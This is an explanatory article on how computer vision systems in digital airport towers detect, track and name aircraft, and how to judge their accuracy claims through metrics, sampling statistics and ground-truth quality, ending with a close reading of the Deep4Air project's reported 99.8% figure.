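# Validating computer vision for aircraft identification in air traffic control before controllers rely on it

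## What a camera system does for a tower controller

An airport tower controller gives aircraft permission to land, take off and cross runways, and keeps them clear of one another and of vehicles on the airfield. Controllers have traditionally done this by looking out of the window, but since 2015 a growing number of airports have replaced or supplemented the window with cameras and screens. Computer vision software can find and follow aircraft in the video, label each one with its call sign, and send a message that a runway is clear. How far a controller can rely on this software depends on what the controller needs to know and how well older sources already supply it.

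### What the controller has to know

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rulebook for American controllers, *Air Traffic Control* (2026), lets them provide service based only on "observed or known traffic and airport conditions". Under the FAA's *Arrival Procedures and Separation*, an arriving aircraft may not cross the landing threshold, where the landing part of the runway begins, until the aircraft that landed before it is clear of the runway. In daylight, however, a small propeller aircraft may land behind another once the first is 3,000 or 4,500 feet past the threshold, if the controller can judge the distance by landmarks. This exception does not apply to an airliner landing behind a landed aircraft.

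The same rules let a controller clear an aircraft to land while the runway is still occupied, provided the controller can see where the aircraft are and judges that the required spacing will exist when the second one arrives. So the controller has to predict where the aircraft will be as well as see where they are.

Take-offs follow similar rules. The FAA's *Departure Procedures and Separation* forbids an aircraft to start its take-off roll until a preceding arrival is clear of the runway, or a preceding departure has passed the far end or turned away (again with shorter distances in some cases). For a crossing, the ground controller, who handles taxiing aircraft, must get approval from the local controller, who is responsible for the runway, and must report when the crossing is complete. Before any landing or take-off, the runway must be free of all *known* vehicles, equipment and people,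 so a controller can follow the rule and still clear an aircraft to use a runway with a truck on it that nobody knows about.

Controllers rely first on their own eyes, which fail in fog, in darkness and behind buildings. Pilots also report their positions by radio, but a pilot can be mistaken, and the controller will not hear one who is on the wrong frequency. *Preventing Landing without Clearance*, an article on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, lists poor visibility, hidden parts of the airfield and unknown aircraft that have not called in as cases where surveillance equipment helps. Flight plans give the call sign, type and route of each expected aircraft, but not its current position. Controllers also have to remember what they have already permitted, and FAA procedures provide memory aids for closed runways, crossings and landing clearances.

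Another electronic sensor is surface movement radar. SKYbrary's *Surface Movement Radar* defines it as radar that detects the principal features on the airport surface, including aircraft and vehicles, and shows them on a display in the tower. It needs no equipment on the aircraft. But a radar echo doesn't identify the aircraft, and rain and grass produce echoes too. The FAA's *Airport Surface Detection Procedures* therefore has the controller identify a target by matching its position with a pilot's report, the view from the tower, or a target already identified on another display. No aircraft may land or begin a take-off roll while the display shows an unidentified target on the runway.

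Cooperative surveillance identifies and locates aircraft by the signals from their transponders. In the version called ADS-B, each aircraft broadcasts its identity and position. This works well when the aircraft has a transponder that is on and correctly set. Otherwise, the display shows nothing or shows the wrong information. Objects without transponders, such as a dog or a dropped suitcase, never appear on it.

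### The digital tower

A digital tower, also called a remote tower, replaces or supplements the window view with cameras and screens. *Guidance Material for Remote and Digital Towers* (2020), from CANSO, the trade body of air navigation providers, describes the concept as allowing tower services from any location. The international rules call the equipment a visual surveillance system. IFATCA (2025), the controllers' federation, quotes their definition of it as an "electro-optical system" that shows traffic and whatever else the controller needs to keep track of the airfield.

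In April 2015, controllers in Sundsvall, Sweden, began remotely controlling traffic at Örnsköldsvik airport. London City Airport, which has far more traffic, followed in 2021. Saab, a manufacturer, and LFV, the Swedish air navigation provider, had demonstrated the concept from a room in Malmö in March 2009, while controllers stayed on duty in the tower at Ängelholm as a fallback. Shadow mode is more cautious because the new system runs on live traffic while controllers work without its output.

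A second paper from IFATCA (2025) notes that the international procedures refer readers to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for design advice. EASA's *Guidance Material on remote aerodrome traffic services* (2023) divides the equipment into a wide view, usually a panorama from one mast, and a steerable zoom camera used like binoculars. It also explains that human depth perception from two eyes works only to about six metres, so controllers never used it to judge distances across an airfield and don't lose it by working from flat screens, which is a common worry. However, some cameras make dusk look brighter than it is, and a controller looking at a thermal image can forget that the pilot is in fog.

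None of this requires software that recognises anything. Even the labels beside aircraft on the screen may come entirely from radar and transponders. EASA calls this "radar tracking" and uses "visual tracking" for tracking by image processing. Many systems could combine the two. A buyer who sees a box and a call sign around a taxiing aircraft can't tell from the screen which of these produced them.

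### From pixels to a position

*Real-time processing of high-resolution video and 3D model-based tracking for remote towers* (Barrowclough, Briseid and colleagues, 2019) describes one visual-tracking chain in enough detail to follow. The researchers worked at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, with video from Sundsvall airport.

The chain starts with up to 14 high-definition cameras side by side, each delivering 30 frames a second. Every camera sets its own exposure, so colour and brightness change abruptly where two images meet, and stitching software evens out these differences. If 14 such cameras covered a full circle, one pixel would span roughly 20 to 40 centimetres at a distance of one kilometre, depending on whether the cameras were mounted in landscape or portrait orientation.

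Next, a neural network called YOLO detects objects. It draws a rectangular box around each one, assigns it to a class (aircraft, vehicle or person) and gives a probability that the class is right. The software discards every detection with a probability of 0.65 or lower. If two boxes of the same class overlap too much, it keeps the more probable one. It measures overlap as intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU is 0 for separate boxes and 1 for identical ones.

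The full picture was too big for the network to process at once. Processing it in 960-pixel squares took a couple of seconds, so the software scanned the whole view only at start-up. After that, it ran the network only where pixels had changed between frames or where it expected to find an object it was already tracking. This is a sensible way to save computation, but if the first scan misses a stationary vehicle on a runway, the software may not check that spot again until the vehicle moves.

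Earlier systems used cruder methods and had other weaknesses. *Deep4Air* (2020), a neural-network project, describes one called INTERVUSE, which detected aircraft when they filled fixed rectangles in the image. Its performance depended on how engineers had placed the rectangles, on camera calibration and on the light. Another system, which used steerable cameras, tended to produce many false alarms.

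Tracking joins the detections in successive frames into one history per object. Barrowclough and colleagues gave every possible pairing of a new detection *d* with a known object *o* a cost:

C(d, o) = 1 − IoU(box of d, box of o) × 0.99^(frames since o was last seen)

A standard algorithm then finds the set of pairings with the best total score. A pairing counts only if its discounted overlap exceeds 0.05. The discount gives older sightings less weight than recent ones.

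The last step converts the pixel into a location on the map. Engineers first work out exactly where each camera is and where it points. The system then extends a line from the camera through the pixel until it meets a three-dimensional model of the ground, and marks that point on the map. This method works only for objects on the surface.

The four controllers who tried a preliminary version thought it was promising and wanted more testing. That seems right, since the tracking had run only in daytime and fairly good visibility. The chain also reports only that an aircraft is present and where it is, not which aircraft it is.

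### Four ways to put a name to an aircraft

Software could recognise an aircraft's type, such as an Airbus A320 or a Boeing 737. That narrows the possibilities, but several A320s may be taxiing at once at a busy airport. Controllers also use type when they point out traffic to another pilot, though by then they usually know which flight it is. Under FAA phraseology, they give an airliner's model, add the company name if confusion is likely, and describe a light aircraft by its colours when that helps ("Blue and white King Air").

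Livery, the airline's paint scheme, further reduces the number of possible matches, but it can mislead because airlines fly leased and borrowed aircraft in other companies' colours. FAA rules allow for this. On first contact, the pilot of an "interchange" aircraft should tell the tower both the company operating the flight and the company name painted on the side.

The registration, the string of letters and digits on the fuselage, belongs to one airframe only. For a private aircraft it is normally also the call sign, so reading it is enough to identify the flight. An airline flight uses a call sign such as "Delta One Hundred", and that number isn't painted on the aircraft. The software would need a current list from the airline of which airframe is flying which service, and airlines swap aircraft at short notice. Registration letters are also often only about 30 centimetres high, which at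 one kilometre is about one pixel of the panorama worked out above, so only a zoom camera pointed at the right aircraft might be able to read them.

The fourth way is to take the name from another data source. The software either copies the label of the transponder position nearest to the video track or takes the name from the flight plan expected at that place and time. For an airliner, this is the only one of the four ways that gives the call sign without a further lookup.

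The camera system also inherits errors in the data it borrows. If a crew has entered the wrong call sign, the system will draw an accurate box around the aircraft and label it with the wrong name. If a transponder is off, the aircraft may go unlabelled or get its neighbour's label. Some foreign registrations begin with a digit, which FAA computers can't process, so the flight plan has a "Q" in front that the controller must not say on the radio. A system that copied this field unchanged would display a different identity from the one used on the radio.

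A subtler problem is false confirmation. A controller who sees the same call sign on the video and on the surface radar display may treat them as two independent sources, when both labels came from one transponder. The video is good evidence that something is there, but its label adds no further evidence about which flight it is. Type recognition could help a little by exposing some errors, such as when the flight plan lists a jet but the image shows a turboprop.

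### One arrival through the chain

EASA suggests testing a visual system with a scenario that involves detecting an aircraft five nautical miles out, recognising it in time to clear it to land, and following it until it has taxied off the runway to the apron, where aircraft park. For example, the aircraft could be an A320 with a second airliner some miles behind it.

At five nautical miles, each pixel of the hypothetical panorama spans two to four metres, so a fuselage seen head-on is one or two pixels wide. The detector may produce no detection, or one that scores below its cut-off. The ground-position method can't locate an aircraft that is still in the air, so any label at this stage probably comes from radar or a transponder.

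An A320 crosses the threshold at about 70 metres a second. EASA cites a recommended maximum video delay of one second, so the aircraft can be about 70 metres ahead of where the screen shows it. Matching the video to more recent transponder data requires correcting for that delay. A frozen image would be worse, because a frozen picture of an empty runway looks the same as a live one. EASA wants the system to let the controller detect a freeze.

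During the landing roll, the aircraft passes from one camera's view to the next. Barrowclough and colleagues found that their exposure correction sometimes flickered when an object crossed the seam between views. The box around the aircraft may also split in two at the seam, and the tracker may start a second history for the aircraft while its name stays with the first. EASA advises designers to keep seams away from runway entrances, exits and holding positions.

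Suppose the A320 slows behind a parked aircraft and disappears from view. With the discount of 0.99 per frame, even a perfectly overlapping box falls below the matching tolerance after about 300 frames, or ten seconds of video if every frame is counted. The software starts a new track only when a detection overlaps almost nothing on its list. If the old entry is still on the list when the aircraft reappears in the same spot, then on a plain reading of the published formulas, the aircraft could belong to no track for some seconds. Other trackers use different settings, but all of them need a rule for lost objects.

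Once the aircraft turns off the runway, its position matters to within metres. For a camera 30 metres up and a kilometre away, an error of half a metre in the modelled ground height shifts the computed position by about 17 metres along the line of sight. An A320 is nearly 38 metres long, so the software can place its nose safely on the taxiway while the tail is still over the runway. Extra cameras close to the holding points reduce the problem, and EASA mentions them for determining runway clearance.

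Finally, the system reports that the A320 has left. The report may be late or refer to the wrong aircraft. It may also be correct about the A320 even though a maintenance truck has driven on behind it.

### Three uses of the same output

How much these errors matter depends on what the controller does with the output. In the least demanding use, the controller looks at the aircraft anyway, and the label saves a glance at another screen. FAA rules for uncertified tower displays set a precedent by limiting them to helping controllers find aircraft by eye or judge where aircraft were relative to known points. For this use, it may be enough to show that labels are usually right, that wrong ones are easy to notice, and that the controller can switch the labels off. The difficulty is keeping controllers from relying on the labels more heavily. EASA warns that overlays can create a dependency, and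 a controller who has seen ten thousand correct labels will probably check the next one less carefully.

A second use is as an independent cross-check, where the camera system catches errors by the controller or in the transponder data. The European ATM Master Plan's *Independent Non Cooperative Surveillance for airport surface using Surface Movement Radar* lists video-based surveillance as an alternate. Validation for this use has to measure performance on the rare occasions when the other source has failed, because a high average over ordinary traffic is weak evidence of that. Fog obscures the view of both the controller and an ordinary camera, and a system that copies its labels from a transponder can't detect that the transponder is wrongly set. False alarms also matter, because controllers start to ignore a warning that is mostly wrong.

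Controllers depend most on a camera system when they issue a clearance based on its report that the runway is clear. A trial at London Heathrow tested such a message for use when low cloud blocks the tower's view. In this use, a wrong report can put a landing aircraft onto an occupied runway while nobody is watching. The developer must show how often the system reports "clear" when the runway is not, across the full range of weather, light and traffic in which controllers will use it. The developer must also define whether the message means that the previous aircraft has left, that the runway is empty, or both, because the rules for the next landing require both.

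Existing equipment tends to stop aircraft rather than clear them to proceed. An unidentified radar target holds up traffic until somebody has accounted for it. SKYbrary's *Surface Movement Radar (SMR)* describes a system that switches on warning lights at runway entrances when the runway is in use, but the lights being off does not clear an aircraft to enter. A runway-clear report, by contrast, gives permission to proceed. It rests partly on the software detecting nothing, which also happens when the software misses something.

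## What an accuracy figure measures

An accuracy figure is the number of times the system was right divided by the number of times somebody checked. Both numbers depend on the developer's choices, such as whether to count video frames or landings, how closely the box the system draws must fit the aircraft, which weather to include and whose record to treat as correct. Two honest teams could test the same cameras on the same day and publish figures of 99% and 90%. Most of the formulas come from computer vision research, which uses them to rank algorithms, so they need some adaptation before they can inform a landing clearance.

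### Boxes

An evaluator usually starts with images in which people have drawn a box around every real object, and compares the software's boxes with theirs. In the scheme that *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) describes, a software box is a true positive if its overlap (IoU) with a real box exceeds a chosen threshold, and a false positive if it doesn't. A real object that the software fails to detect is a false negative. In a tower, a false positive is a false alarm and a false negative is a miss. Two ratios follow:

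precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Suppose the images contain 1,000 aircraft and the software draws 990 boxes, of which 970 match. Precision is 970/990, or 98%. Recall is 970/1,000, or 97%, so the miss rate is 3%.

The overlap threshold, commonly 0.5, determines which detections count as correct. An A320 seen from the side fills a box about 38 metres long. If the software draws a box around only the front 20 metres, the IoU is 0.53. At a threshold of 0.5, this counts as a correct detection, even though the box leaves out 18 metres of fuselage and tail that may still be over the runway. A test of runway clearance needs a stricter threshold or, better, a direct measurement of the error at the tail.

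The same threshold can be too strict for distant aircraft. If a square box 100 pixels wide is two pixels off to one side, its IoU is 0.96. The same error gives 0.67 for a 10-pixel box and 0.2 for a 3-pixel box. Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues (2022) noted this sensitivity and tracked the centres of objects instead in *AirTrack*, a camera system that lets drones spot other aircraft. AIcrowd's *Airborne Object Tracking Challenge*, a competition on the same problem, enlarged tiny boxes to a minimum area before comparing them. Both solutions are sensible, but they make it hard to compare recall figures between projects.

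Precision and recall also depend on the cut-off for the software's confidence scores (0.65 in the Sundsvall system). A lower cut-off generally raises recall and lowers precision. Researchers plot precision against recall for every possible cut-off and take the area under the curve, which they call average precision (AP). *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Object Detectors* (2021) gives the usual extension to several classes of object, mean average precision (mAP):

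AP = area under the precision–recall curve

mAP = (AP of class 1 + AP of class 2 + … + AP of class K) / K

This is a good way to choose between neural networks, but it's less useful to a tower, which runs the software at a single cut-off. Averaging over classes can also hide poor performance on one of them. A system with an AP of 0.99 for aircraft and 0.61 for vehicles has an mAP of 0.80, and so does a system with 0.80 for both. The first system is worse at detecting vehicles, including the forgotten truck on the runway.

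Neither ratio gives the number of false alarms in an hour's work. Nobody can count all the places where the software correctly drew nothing, so evaluators divide false alarms by images or by hours. One AIcrowd contest allowed at most 0.0005 false reports per image, and the other allowed 0.5 false alarms per flight hour. The cameras took ten images a second, so the limit per image equals 18 false reports an hour. Much of the gap arises because a false track counts only once toward the hourly figure, however many images it appears in. If every false track lasted 3.6 seconds, the two limits would be the same.

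### Tracks and names

A tracker gives each object a number and should keep that number on it from frame to frame. If the number on an object changes, the evaluator records an identity switch. The most common score is multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA):

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false positives + identity switches) / (real objects, added up over all frames)

*HOTA* (Luiten, Ošep and colleagues, 2020) lists nine problems with this formula. For the ten leading trackers on a public benchmark, misses and false positives together outnumbered identity switches by about 99 to 1, so MOTA was almost entirely a detection score. MOTA also depends on the frame rate. In one of the paper's examples, a tracker changes an object's number once in a short clip. MOTA is 0.99 at 40 frames a second and 0.90 at 4, for the same mistake at the same moment.

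MOTA also does not count one mistake that is serious at an airport. If a taxiing aircraft disappears behind a hangar and a different aircraft comes out, the tracker may give the second aircraft the first one's tracking number. The controller's screen then shows the second aircraft with the first one's call sign. MOTA can still be 1.0, because neither aircraft's number changed and so no identity switch is counted.

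Two other scores handle this better. IDF1 pairs each real object with the single software track that fits it best over the whole video, and treats everything outside those pairs as an error:

IDF1 = matched / (matched + ½ × unmatched real detections + ½ × unmatched software detections)

HOTA, the score that Luiten and colleagues propose, combines detection with association, which means keeping the same number on the same object:

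HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

DetA is true positives divided by the sum of true positives, false positives and misses. AssA applies the same ratio to tracks. For each correct detection, the evaluator calculates the share of the real path and the software track that coincide, and averages these shares. The evaluator repeats the calculation at 19 overlap thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.95, and averages the results. In the clip with one change of number, HOTA is 0.71 and IDF1 is 0.5 at both frame rates.

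*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends reporting IDF1 or HOTA beside MOTA, which seems like a minimum for a tower. The standard HOTA score uses the whole video, so a label's score at one moment depends partly on later frames, but a controller acts on the label before those frames arrive. Luiten and colleagues also offer an "online" version that uses only the frames up to that moment, which would suit a tower better.

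These scores measure whether the tracker's number stays on the same object, not whether the aircraft's name is correct. The number is arbitrary, so MOTA, IDF1 and HOTA can all be perfect even if the software gives an aircraft the wrong call sign when it first appears and keeps that call sign until the gate. Measuring identification requires separate figures for the share of displayed names that are wrong and the share of aircraft with no name.

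Standards for older equipment already partly separate these measures. ETSI's *Advanced Surface Movement Guidance and Control System (A-SMGCS)* (2020), a European standard for airport surface surveillance, has separate requirements for identification, accuracy, resolution, update rate and coverage. *Suggestions of Performance Parameters of Radar System and relavent Test Methods* (2022), a working paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, lists a radar's probability of detection, probability of false targets and position accuracy separately. Its revised list drops an earlier entry for aircraft identification error, but tests of a camera system that displays call signs should include it.

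### Frames, aircraft and runway movements

The unit of counting can change a score more than any improvement to the software. Suppose a system processes video of 100 landings at ten frames a second, with each aircraft in view for 90 seconds, for a total of 90,000 frames. If the software misses the aircraft in 900 of them, its recall per frame is 99%. Suppose also that the tracker can bridge a gap of one frame, but the software treats an aircraft it has lost for several seconds as having left the runway. Scores that count other units then depend on whether the 900 missed frames are scattered or consecutive.

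| Where the 900 missed frames fall | Per frame | Per aircraft: found at some point | Per runway movement: correct runway-clear report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine scattered frames in every landing | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Every frame of one landing | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Nine seconds at the runway exit in ten landings | 99% | 100% | 90% |

*Deep4Air* treats misses in some frames as acceptable because the tracker can link an aircraft to its last detection. This works for scattered misses, but not when the system misses an aircraft for nine seconds at the exit. A controller who uses the runway-clear report needs the information in the last column, which can't be worked out from the first.

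Counting by event requires detailed definitions. AIcrowd's competition defined an "encounter" as a stretch of video in which another aircraft came within a set distance. The software succeeded only if it tracked the aircraft for at least three seconds, either before the aircraft was within 300 metres or during the first three seconds of the encounter. AIcrowd's baseline software scored 0.669 by encounter and 0.6265 by frame. An airport version would need equally exact rules, for example that the software must follow the aircraft without a break from the threshold until the aircraft's tail is past the holding point.

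Counting frames also makes a test look bigger than it is. At 30 frames a second, one landing yields 2,700 images in 90 seconds, all of the same aircraft in the same paint and the same light. If low sun behind the aircraft defeats the software in one frame, it will very probably defeat it in the next. Those frames aren't 2,700 independent chances to be right or wrong. A standard statistical correction gives the equivalent number of independent cases:

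effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of frames, *m* is the number per aircraft, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same aircraft, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all right or all wrong together). *Deep4Air* checked its position estimates on 21,524 points from only 90 aircraft movements, or about 239 points each. Those points would be equivalent to about 870 independent ones if ρ were 0.1, about 180 if it were 0.5, and 90 if it were 1.

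Even separate recordings can share a cause of failure. The AIcrowd data has 5.9 million images but only 4,943 sequences of about two minutes, which the organisers cut from longer recordings. They put all the footage from each day in either the training set or the sets used for testing, so that the software couldn't do well in testing by learning what a particular day looked like.

### False "clear" and false "occupied"

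A runway-clear system can wrongly report a runway as clear, or wrongly treat it as occupied. Each error needs its own rate:

false-clear rate = wrong "clear" reports / occasions when the runway was occupied

false-occupied rate = wrong "occupied" reports / occasions when the runway was clear

A false "clear" is a miss and endangers the next landing, while a false "occupied" is a false alarm and delays flights. Sumner writes in a trade-press article on the Heathrow trial that a delay of 15 to 20 seconds per flight can cut the airport's capacity by 20%, but a false "clear" is still the worse error. Two systems that each make ten errors in 10,000 reports are both 99.9% accurate, even if one makes only false "occupied" errors, which are a nuisance, and the other makes only false "clear" errors, which make it unusable.

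Developers can usually reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other. For example, they can make the software wait until it has seen the whole aircraft beyond the holding point for several seconds, which reduces false "clear" reports but delays some correct ones. This may lower a combined score even though it makes the system safer.

For example, Luiten and colleagues show that MOTA equals recall × (2 − 1/precision) when there are no identity switches. A tracker that misses half of all objects but never draws a false box scores 0.5, while one that finds every object but draws one false box for each real object scores 0. Researchers who tune their software for the best MOTA therefore have a reason to suppress doubtful detections, even though a controller would want to know about a doubtful detection on a runway.

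The evaluator also has to decide in advance how to count mistimed reports. If the software reports "clear" ten seconds early, the report is false for those ten seconds, during which an aircraft on approach covers about 700 metres. A test that only records whether the software eventually reported "clear" would not count this error.

### Small percentages at a busy airport

At an airport with 1,300 movements a day, a system that handles 99% of them correctly makes 13 errors a day. At 99.9% it makes 1.3 a day, and at 99.99% about one a week. The acceptable rate depends on the kind of error, since one missing label a week is trivial but one false "clear" a week would end the project.

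Rare errors also make life hard for any system that is supposed to catch them. Suppose one label in 10,000 is wrong, and a checking program flags 99% of wrong labels along with 1% of right ones. Out of a million labels, 100 are wrong and the program flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 right ones, which is 9,999. So of its 10,098 alerts, only 99 are true, or about 1%. In general, where *p* is the share of labels that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong labels the program flags, and *f* the share of right labels it flags:

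share of alerts that are true = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

With one label per movement, the controllers at this airport would get about 13 false alerts every day and a true one roughly every eight days. So few alerts are true because wrong labels are rare (they have a low base rate). Even if the program caught every wrong label, only about 1% of alerts would still be true. To make half of the alerts true, the developer would have to cut false flags from one in 100 correct labels to about one in 10,000.

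The example also shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. The checking program is 99% accurate, but a program that never raised an alert would catch nothing and still be 99.99% accurate.

### A trial without errors

Developers may report a trial with no errors. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressed the same situation in surgery, where some surgeons were claiming series of operations without a death. They recommended the rule of three. If an event hasn't occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*.

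The rule takes one line to derive. If each case goes wrong with probability *p*, the chance of *n* cases in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 2.996/n, or about 3/n

If the true error rate were higher than 3/*n*, a trial of *n* identifications would have had at least a 95% chance of producing an error. The true rate may be far lower, but a trial of this size can't show that.

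Avionics International's *NATS Continues Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Low Visibility Procedures at Heathrow* reports that NATS, the British air navigation provider, analysed more than 40,000 Heathrow arrivals in its trial, but it gives no error count. If, hypothetically, there were no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 3/40,000, or 7.5 in 100,000. At that rate, an airport with 650 arrivals a day would average one error about every three weeks.

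The bound is much weaker for fog and low cloud, the conditions that matter. Sumner estimates that these obscure Heathrow's tower for roughly twelve days a year, or about 3% of the time. If 3% of the 40,000 arrivals came in low cloud, the bound for those 1,200 is 3/1,200, or 0.25% (one in 400). The other 38,800 arrivals don't tighten this bound unless somebody can show that the software performs equally well in both conditions, which is in doubt. The same rule for calculating the bound is normal practice in drug safety, where *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies it separately to age and gender groups.

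To show an error rate below one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million cases without an error, which would take more than 12 years at 650 arrivals a day. A single error raises the requirement to about 4.7 million cases, or 20 years. Only 3% of arrivals are in low cloud, so collecting 3 million cases in those conditions would take over 400 years. No airport can establish a rate this low by counting landings, so anyone who claims one must be relying on something else, such as an argument about independent back-up systems.

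These calculations also rest on conditions that an airport trial doesn't fully meet. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, states them as independent events with a constant probability. A software update can change the probability, so strictly the count should restart with each new version. Pooling data from several airports gives more cases, but their cameras and runway exits differ, so the probability may differ too. Independence is also doubtful, because arrivals on the same morning often share the same poor visibility. If the 1,200 low-cloud arrivals came from twelve mornings, and the software tended to work or fail for a whole morning at a time, the effective sample size would be twelve. That is too few for the rule of three, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 22% of mornings.

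*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that estimates can become too pessimistic when analysts combine several upper bounds on error rates. Suppose a developer tests five stages of the chain, from detection to the final message, on 40,000 cases each and finds no errors. Adding the five bounds gives an upper bound of 37.5 errors in 100,000 cases. Testing the whole chain on 40,000 cases, again with no errors, gives 7.5. The end-to-end test is more informative, and it also covers faults that arise between stages.

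*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) goes further and argues that analysts should use everything they already know about the risk instead of feeding a cautious upper bound into later calculations. This is reasonable where there is a long record of similar cases. A new vision system in fog has little such record, and the prior knowledge would come largely from the developer, so a regulator has good reason to want the upper bound as well.

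### Conditions and confidence scores

An overall figure is an average weighted by how common each condition is:

overall accuracy = sum over conditions of (share of cases × accuracy in that condition)

If a system is right in 99.9% of cases in clear weather and 90% in low cloud, and low cloud makes up 3% of cases, its overall accuracy is 99.6%. If overall accuracy were 99%, all the errors could be in low cloud, where accuracy would then be only 67%. A developer should therefore publish a separate figure for each condition, along with the number of cases behind it. The overall figure also depends on the mix of conditions in the test data. In the AIcrowd sequences, 69% had good visibility and 5% had poor visibility, and the aircraft flew only in daylight. A score on that data mainly measures accuracy in good visibility and doesn't measure accuracy at night.

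Confidence scores might seem to solve this, since the software could show the controller when it is unsure. That works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that detections with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time, those with 0.6 are right 60% of the time, and so on. To test this, an evaluator sorts detections into groups by score and compares each group's average score with the share that were right. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

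ECE = sum over groups of (share of detections in the group × |share right − average score|)

If 1,000 detections have confidence scores of about 0.95 but only 800 are correct, the software is overconfident for that group, with a gap of about 0.15 between confidence and accuracy.

Like accuracy, calibration is an average. Suppose a system gives 1,000 detections a score of 0.95, with 900 of them in clear weather and 100 in fog. If 891 of the clear-weather detections and 59 of the fog detections are right, the total is 950 and the calibration at that score is perfect, even though only 59% of the fog detections are right. A cut-off that works well on a clear day could therefore let through many errors in fog, with no change in the scores to indicate the problem.

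Calibration has further limits in a tower. The score on a box does not measure whether the call sign is right. Very high scores are also hard to verify, because supporting a score of 0.9999 takes about 30,000 cases without an error. A truck that the software misses has no box, so it has no score to calibrate.

### Who says what really happened

All of these figures depend on the ground truth, which comes from people who label the video, from radar and transponders, or from a simulator. The human labels and the radar and transponder data contain errors.

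Suppose the reference record is wrong in one case in 1,000 and the system in one case in 10,000. In 10,000 cases, the evaluator will find about 11 disagreements, ten of them caused by errors in the record. The system will appear to be 99.89% accurate when it is really 99.99% accurate. It is worth rechecking the 11 cases and correcting the record, but this covers only disagreements, so it can't find a case in which the system and the record are wrong in the same way.

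Errors shared by the system and the reference data are the more serious problem. If a system copies its call signs from transponders and the evaluator scores it against transponder data, it will score 100% even when a transponder is set to the wrong call sign. A test of identification therefore needs a source that the system doesn't use, such as registrations that observers read from the aircraft and match to the airline's records.

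An accuracy figure is also limited by the precision of the measurements behind it. *Deep4Air* cites an average position error of about 7 metres for ASDE-X, an American surface surveillance system, with individual errors sometimes above 24 metres. Such data can confirm that an aircraft is on a taxiway, but not whether its tail has cleared the runway by five metres. The evaluator also needs more than one position per second, since an aircraft leaving the runway at 10 metres a second moves 10 metres between one-second updates. To allow for imprecise labels, AIcrowd counted a box as neither a match nor a false alarm if its overlap with a real object fell within a middle range. This is fair to the competitors, but an airport using the same method should publish how many cases fell in that range.

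A trial can also appear error-free because nobody looked hard enough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to check how thorough the search for harm was before accepting that none occurred. If the trial's reviewers would notice only a fraction *d* of the errors, the rule of three gives a bound of 3/(n × d). With 40,000 arrivals and reviewers who would catch half of the false "clear" reports, the bound doubles from 7.5 to 15 in 100,000.

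### Questions to ask about an accuracy claim

A controller or regulator who reads that a system is "99.9% accurate" should first ask which task the figure refers to, since a system can score differently on finding an aircraft, following it, naming it and reporting the runway clear. For runway-clear reports, they should ask for the false-clear rate on its own. They also need to know whether the figure counts frames, aircraft or runway movements, how many of them were in the sample, and how many separate days the sample covers. They should ask how many of the cases were at night, in fog or in low cloud, and what the score was in each condition. Finally, they should ask where the ground truth came from, how often it is wrong, and whether the system uses the same source.

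A claim that covered all of these points would be longer and less impressive, as in this invented example: "In 1,200 landings in low cloud, on 40 separate days, this version of the software never reported the runway clear while any part of the landed aircraft was still on it. Two reviewers checked every landing on close-range video that the software did not use. If landings are independent, the 95% upper bound on the false-clear rate is 0.25%."

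## Tests on recorded airport video

Developers test vision software on stored video before anyone connects it to a working tower, comparing its output with a record of what the video contains. These tests are inexpensive, and developers can repeat them on the same footage after every change to the software. The footage may come from a real airport or from a simulator, which supplies the exact position of every aircraft but produces cleaner images than a real camera.

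### What Deep4Air's 99.8% counts

The abstract of *Deep4Air*, the neural-network project from 2020, reports an "average precision of detection and tracking of up to 99.8% on simulated data". It also mentions validation on video from the digital tower at George Bush Intercontinental Airport in Houston. The paper gives enough detail to trace the 99.8% figure.

The researchers, most of them at Nanyang Technological University, said privacy concerns kept them from getting enough real tower video. They used a simulator to generate video of Singapore's Changi Airport as seen from an 80-metre tower. They made one set of videos for training and another, with the same properties, for testing. Each set covered seven combinations of weather and time of day. The team drew boxes by hand around the aircraft in one frame per second, which produced 14,184 training images and 14,414 test images, the latter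 from about four hours of video. They held back a tenth of the training images for tuning.

They built their own network, AirNet, in four versions that take images of different widths, and compared it with three existing networks, of which RetinaNet performed best.

| Network | Image width (pixels) | Time per image (milliseconds) | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirNet | 1,152 | 127 | 97.9% |
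| AirNet | 1,408 | 155 | 98.6% |
| AirNet | 1,664 | 195 | 99.6% |
| AirNet | 1,920 | 230 | 99.8% |
| RetinaNet | 1,920 | 298 | 99.9% |

The 99.8% in the abstract is the score of the slowest version of AirNet, which the complete system doesn't use. The researchers chose the fastest version instead, which was reasonable for live video, but it scored 97.9%, so its shortfall from a perfect score is about ten times larger. Every network in the comparison scored above 97%, which suggests that the test was easy. The reasons given in the paper are that there was only one class of object and that the aircraft never overlapped when seen from such a tall tower.

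The 99.8% score is an average precision for boxes on single images, not the share of aircraft the software found. The paper doesn't state how closely a box had to fit an aircraft to count as correct. It shows results by weather only as curves, which are worst for night and worse for snow than for rain. The abstract mentions tracking, but the paper gives no tracking score.

In a separate test, half of the position estimates were within 5.9 metres of the true position, but one in twenty was off by more than 16.9 metres, nearly half the length of an A320.

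Call signs and aircraft types came from radar data, and the paper doesn't report how often the software matched an aircraft to the right radar track.

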